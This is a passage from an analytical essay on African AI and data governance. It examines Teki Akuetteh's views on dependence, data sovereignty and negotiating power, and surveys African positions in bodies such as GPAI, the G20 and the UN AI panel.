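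The summit's record gives some grounds for concern. Meta's head of privacy policy for the region sat on the AI panel, according to Africa Digital Rights Hub, and a panellist used Meta's principles for responsible AI to show how data protection could apply to the industry. The panel also favoured broad principles over detailed AI rules, which would suit Meta, though many people with no tie to the company also prefer them. However, to keep the continent from becoming a dumping ground for harmful AI systems, panellists suggested that Africa license systems before companies deploy them, which would mean more work and delay for Meta.

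Banning corporate sponsorship altogether would protect African groups' independence but might leave them more dependent on foreign foundations, or unable to hold conferences. A more workable version of Akuetteh's rule would let companies help fund conferences but not research about themselves. The organisers would publish the amounts, choose speakers without consulting sponsors, and make sure they could survive losing any one company's support.

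### Data colonialism

Some scholars compare Africa's dependence to colonialism. Data colonialism is the claim that taking data from people and countries for outsiders' profit resembles colonial extraction. *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa’s future development* (Salami, 2024) uses the related term "digital colonialism". Narrowly, it means the extraction and control of citizens' data, with or without their explicit consent, through networks that Western companies own. More broadly, it means the use of digital technology to dominate another nation politically, economically and socially. The narrower definition leaves out Chinese companies, but *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) treats them as part of the same problem, citing Huawei's plans to invest $430 million in African data centres.

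One of Salami's examples is Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave people free access to parts of the internet while the company collected data about their activity there. She also includes labour, such as that of Kenyan content moderators who worked for the outsourcing company Sama, some for as little as $1.50 an hour. Barrett (2026), in *Toward Self-Determined AI Development in Africa*, thinks the term "data colonialism" does not fully describe the reality, and places AI in a longer history of exploitation that includes slavery and the extraction of minerals.

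Akuetteh does not use the phrase in the Oxford interview. Her view overlaps with the theory on ownership but differs on causes and remedies:

| Question | Scholars of data or digital colonialism | Akuetteh in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology? | Powerful foreign companies | Mostly outsiders |
| What do Africans get from it? | Some benefits, such as better internet access, while most of the profit goes abroad | Benefits as consumers, but little they can call their own |
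| Why does the dependence last? | Colonial inequalities, corporate power and weak regulation | Africa lacks a strong position of its own and often fails to carry out its plans |
| What should change? | Salami wants better laws and African ownership; Barrett wants to end exploitative relationships | Governments should set conditions when they buy, act together and find a niche |

The difference would affect the ministry buying an AI tutor. Akuetteh's conditions would mainly ensure that the company kept pupils' data safe and obeyed the law. Salami's argument also concerns who profits if the company uses pupils' work to improve a product it sells worldwide. The ministry could forbid that use or ask for something in return, such as a lower price, but a standard impact assessment might not prompt it to do either.

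One objection to the colonial analogy is that it obscures African choices. Ghana's government, for example, chose to sign agreements with Google and the United Arab Emirates. Africans have also built technology on their own terms. Masakhane, a grassroots group that develops language technology, discourages "parachute research", in which outsiders collect findings from African communities and leave them with little benefit. One reply is that people can choose freely and still have only bad options. If Ghana can't afford enough computing power of its own, it has a real but limited choice of foreign suppliers. The analogy is more useful for explaining why the options are so poor than for excusing a minister who signed a bad contract.

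Others object to the usual remedy, data sovereignty, because governments can use it to shield themselves from their own citizens. Soy concedes that some have invoked it to justify internet shutdowns and surveillance of the opposition, but she argues that the principle is sound and that the test should be whether citizens benefit from the state's control and have rights under it. She adds that the African Union's data policy framework calls for independent regulators with real investigative powers.

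Her test is a good one, but it depends on regulators who can refuse their own governments, and Niger has just abolished its data protection authority. In Ghana, Kavaarpuo has proposed keeping at least a copy of health, financial, energy and natural resource data in the country, according to Graphic Online. A local copy would help if a foreign supplier cut off its service, but would not stop foreign authorities from demanding the original. *Ghana Begins Work on National AI Computing Centre* (Fantevi, 2026) reports that the government's G-Cloud platform already hosts data locally for state, financial and educational institutions. That may make the data harder for American courts to reach, but it also puts bank and school records on a platform run by the Ghanaian state, so the Commission would need the power to inspect it.

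## African influence in international AI and data negotiations

Ghana can decide who inspects records on its own servers, but it has much less say over laws that other governments write. For example, a company in Accra that sells AI software for screening job applicants in France has to follow the EU's AI Act, which no African government had a vote on.

### What Akuetteh means by agency

The Global Economic Governance Programme asked Akuetteh how much power African states have to choose their own course when European laws like the AI Act influence theirs. She answered that it depends on Africans themselves, because no single country or region decides for a whole continent. Europe, Asia and others approach Africa because they see how it can serve them. That should give African governments leverage, but she thinks Africa often "lacks a solid presence at the negotiating table".

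Akuetteh wants African governments to understand their own circumstances and limits, know what they are trying to achieve, and take concrete steps towards it. Sending more delegates would not be enough, and in her view a strategy document alone changes little. If Ghana asked the EU to accept AI safety tests done in Accra, for example, the EU would have little reason to agree unless Ghana had a laboratory that could do them.

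Togo shows that a small country can gain from knowing what it wants. Its government insisted that the supplier of its biometric identity system train local staff to international standards, according to *Negotiating Africa's Digital Partnerships amid Geopolitical Competition* (2024), a report by the Canadian think tank CIGI on a series of interviews that includes one with Akuetteh.

### Why a common position might help

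Akuetteh also wants African countries to "speak with one voice". Her remark that the GDPR needed more than one or two countries behind it also applies to African countries. Foreign companies might give up customers in one country to avoid a strict law, but few would give up the whole European market.

The comparison works less well for Africa because its consumers have less money to spend and the African Union can punish members that ignore its decisions but seldom does. A common African position should count for more in the United Nations General Assembly, where each country has one vote regardless of wealth and Africa's 54 member states hold 28% of the votes.

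CIGI found in 2024 that African countries still struggled to form a common voice on digital issues, because larger countries often negotiated alone and cared more about attracting foreign investment. Larger countries may have good reason to negotiate alone, as with Kenya's bid for an EU adequacy decision ahead of its neighbours. Small countries have the most to gain from a common position, but it would carry much less weight without the large ones.

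African countries can also vote alike without having decided what they want. CIGI reported that they tended to side with China and Russia in negotiations on one article of the UN Cybercrime Treaty. Siding with them would meet Akuetteh's standard only if the African governments had first decided that it served their own aims.

### Akuetteh's seats on international bodies

Akuetteh has advised several international bodies. These positions gave her access to people who write rules, but none let her make binding rules herself.

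Akuetteh's best-documented work was for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that became part of the OECD in mid-2024. From 2020 until the end of 2022, she belonged to its data governance working group, which did research and offered advice. GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2020) lists only two members from African organisations, Akuetteh and Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa, a South African think tank. It lists UNESCO beside each of their countries, which suggests that the UN agency nominated them.

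Akuetteh co-led the group's project on data trusts with Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Seongtak Oh of South Korea's National Information Society Agency. In a data trust, independent trustees manage data and have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people they serve. The project studied whether trusts could help cyclists in London, small farmers in India and people displaced by climate change in Peru, according to GPAI's *Data Governance Working Group Report* (2022).

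The London trust looked feasible. It would let cyclists pool data about their journeys and use it to argue for better cycle routes. The Indian and Peruvian trusts faced more obstacles, especially because a trust relies on data rights that local law may not provide. The team recommended looking at other community organisations that manage data without such trustees. It then began work on migration around Lake Chad, where it planned to design rules for sharing data with affected communities.

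This is evidence for Akuetteh's view that institutions need to be adapted to local conditions, though it does not show which ideas were hers. She also advised the group's data justice project, which recommended that policymakers move beyond "one-size-fits-all solutions". Both projects expressed the experts' opinions and did not bind any government.

Her work with privacy regulators is harder to trace. She sat on the advisory committee for the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners in 2018, according to Africa Digital Rights Hub's *Ms. Teki Akuetteh*. The conference is now called the Global Privacy Assembly. Its member regulators adopt joint resolutions, but these do not bind governments. Since 2021 the Assembly has also had a panel of outside advisers. The 16 people on its list include neither Akuetteh nor anyone from an African institution.

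She has also been a member of the privacy advisory group of UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation initiative. Members discuss responsible uses of data and serve in a personal capacity, according to UN Global Pulse. The group dates from 2014 and became a larger expert group on data and AI in 2019, according to LIRNEasia's *Chair reappointed to UN Global Pulse Expert Group on Governance of Data* (2019). The UN's development group thanked the advisory group as a whole for contributing to its guidance note on big data for UN agencies (UNDG, 2017). Akuetteh's biography gives no dates for her membership, so she may have joined after the note was published.

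Think20, a network of think tanks that advises the G20 group of major economies, brought her closer to heads of government. Under Brazil's presidency in 2024, she was one of three experts responsible for data protection and cybersecurity, according to T20 Brasil's *TF05 Inclusive digital transformation*. The next year, when South Africa held the presidency, she co-chaired the digital task force with Gillwald and Stephanie Diepeveen of ODI, a British think tank. The task forces collect policy briefs and help prepare a communiqué for G20 officials, according to Research ICT Africa's *Dr Alison Gillwald to Co-Chair T20 Task Force on Digital Transformation* (2025), but the officials don't have to act on it.

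T20 South Africa's *T20 Communiqué 2025* (2025) called on the G20 to address digital inequality and the infrastructure needed for fair data governance. That November, G20 leaders promised to work towards universal internet access and halve the digital gender gap by 2030. They had already made the gender gap promise in New Delhi in 2023, so the task force deserves little credit for it.

### Civil society and the Kenyan courts

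Akuetteh thinks civil society groups can supply expertise that governments cannot afford. These groups can hire consultants from around the world, publish findings quickly, and bring officials together with others who have a stake in a policy. CIGI names her organisation as an example, but its description closely follows her interview, so it adds little independent evidence.

Companies can be better placed than advocacy groups to influence African governments. Google and Huawei are among the large funders of Smart Africa, the alliance of African governments, and CIGI reports that this gives them privileged access to policymakers and heads of state. An advocacy group may never get that access, even if its research is good.

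Civil society can go to court when persuasion fails. Akuetteh gives the example of a case over Kenya's digital identity system, Huduma Namba, and says the case led to the country's data protection law. The system was meant to give each resident a single identity number linked to biometric data. The Nubian Rights Forum and other groups challenged it in early 2019, and that April the High Court barred the government from making registration compulsory while the case continued. Kenya's president signed the Data Protection Act in November 2019. In January 2020, the court ruled that the system could continue only if the government put a comprehensive regulatory framework in place.

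The dates partly support Akuetteh. The law came after the lawsuit began, so the case could have pressured the government to pass it. But a government task force had already published a draft data protection bill in 2018, so the lawsuit probably sped up a law that was already in preparation.

A later case better supports her broader claim that civil society can hold governments to account. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, challenged the government's decision to issue Huduma cards. In October 2021 the High Court quashed the decision because the government had not first carried out the data protection impact assessment that the 2019 Act required. The institute won by getting an existing law enforced, which is the kind of follow-through Akuetteh finds lacking.

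### African positions on AI since 2024

Her interview dates from 2024 or earlier, and African governments have since become more active in AI policy. The African Union's Executive Council approved a continental AI strategy in July 2024. *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, by Akana and King'ori, describes the strategy's five areas of focus, which include building AI capabilities and reducing risks, and its fifteen action points. The strategy recommends that governments apply and amend existing laws, identify gaps in them, and set up independent institutions to oversee AI. It also proposes a regional ethics board to review plans for large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies.

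The African Union's continental AI strategy sets a timetable as well as goals. Governments were to write national strategies, create oversight structures and raise money in 2025 and 2026. A review follows in 2027, and the main projects start in 2028. Ghana launched its national strategy in April 2026, within the first phase. But Benin, Egypt, Nigeria and several others had theirs before the continental strategy or soon after it, so counting national strategies is a poor way to measure the African Union's influence. The 2027 review would be more informative if it counted working institutions and the money governments had provided.

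African governments took another common position in April 2025, when a summit in Kigali produced the *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence*. The declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI fund. This gives negotiators a specific amount to request, but the declaration does not oblige anyone to contribute.

South Africa's G20 presidency, which ran from December 2024 to November 2025, gave an African government control of the agenda. Mondli Gungubele, its deputy communications minister, called it "an African presidency" and said the G20's AI task force was meant to shape AI governance, not only draft text. The African Union, which had recently joined the G20, worked alongside South Africa.

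The leaders' declaration from the Johannesburg summit in November included text on AI that recognised the importance of data protection, transparency, explainability and human rights, according to Information Regulator South Africa's *Information Regulator Welcomes the Focus on Data Protection and Transparency Commitments* (2025). It also launched an AI for Africa Initiative, which TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* describes as a voluntary platform. The United States, the government with the most power over leading AI companies, boycotted the summit and took no part in these commitments.

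iAfrica reported that leaders endorsed a planned $100 million fund for African start-ups. That is less than half of what Ghana's president has promised for a single computing centre.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, for three years. The panel assesses evidence and publishes annual reports, but it cannot make rules. Eight members are from African countries, by the United Nations' *Panel Members*:

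| Measure | Africa's share | Equivalent seats out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 20% | 8 |
| World population | About 19% | 7 to 8 |
| UN member states | 28% | 11 |

Africa therefore has about as many seats as its share of the world's population would suggest, and about three fewer than its share of the world's countries would. Akuetteh's description of Africa's presence as weak doesn't fit these figures well.

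Four of the eight members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America, and a fifth leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda have their main posts at African universities. Researchers abroad can know African conditions well, and one of them, Tegawendé Bissyandé, co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. But the careers of those abroad suggest that African institutions struggle to keep AI specialists, much as Ghana's government lost its digital lawyers to telecoms companies.

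All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so the eight from Africa do not represent African governments. Those governments could vote on the appointments in the General Assembly, which approved them by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Keeping up with UN contributions is one of the cheaper ways for a government to maintain a presence there. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana and Togo had paid enough of their arrears to fall below the level at which a country can lose its vote.

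The panel's preliminary report, published in mid-2026, warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. AI mainly benefits places that already have institutions, skills and data, according to UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026). Elsewhere, it can displace workers and leave communities dependent on systems that others designed without considering them. The United Nations also says that governments are making decisions using evidence that may not reflect local conditions. African panel members could help by bringing in research from the continent.

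Governments discussed the findings at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In their summary, the meeting's main output, the two co-chairs stressed that developing countries need the capacity to build and govern AI as well as access to it, and recorded calls for more investment in computing power, data and skills. Akuetteh had similarly complained that Africans were mainly consumers of technology.

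None of the four co-chairs was African. The Dialogue's co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, and the panel elected co-chairs from Canada and the Philippines.

### Whether seats bring influence

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still argue that attending more meetings has gained Africa little influence. The UN panel only advises, the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion, and the G20's AI platform for Africa is voluntary. African policies also still borrow from abroad. The African Union's strategy suggests that governments consider the EU's AI Act as an example of best practice, and Rwanda's national policy emphasises adopting global best practices.

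Governments everywhere borrow laws, and they can do so while pursuing their own aims. Akuetteh asks African countries to adapt the GDPR to their circumstances rather than reject it. The African Union looked at Southeast Asia's guide to AI governance and a Latin American declaration, and chose priorities such as farming, health care and public services. Benin plans mainly to update its existing rules and institutions for AI. These choices are compatible with agency, provided that governments check whether they can carry out the rules they borrow. They have been unable to carry out many data protection laws.

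The charge about influence is harder to answer. Advisory bodies can affect later rules by deciding which problems governments take seriously, and the emphasis on capacity in Geneva may be an early example. But many developing countries wanted that emphasis, so African countries' contribution to it is unclear. Better evidence would be a non-African government or company changing its rules, or committing money, because African states had jointly asked it to.

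At the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, African governments could make one costed request, such as contributions to the fund they proposed in Kigali, and name the institution that would manage the money.
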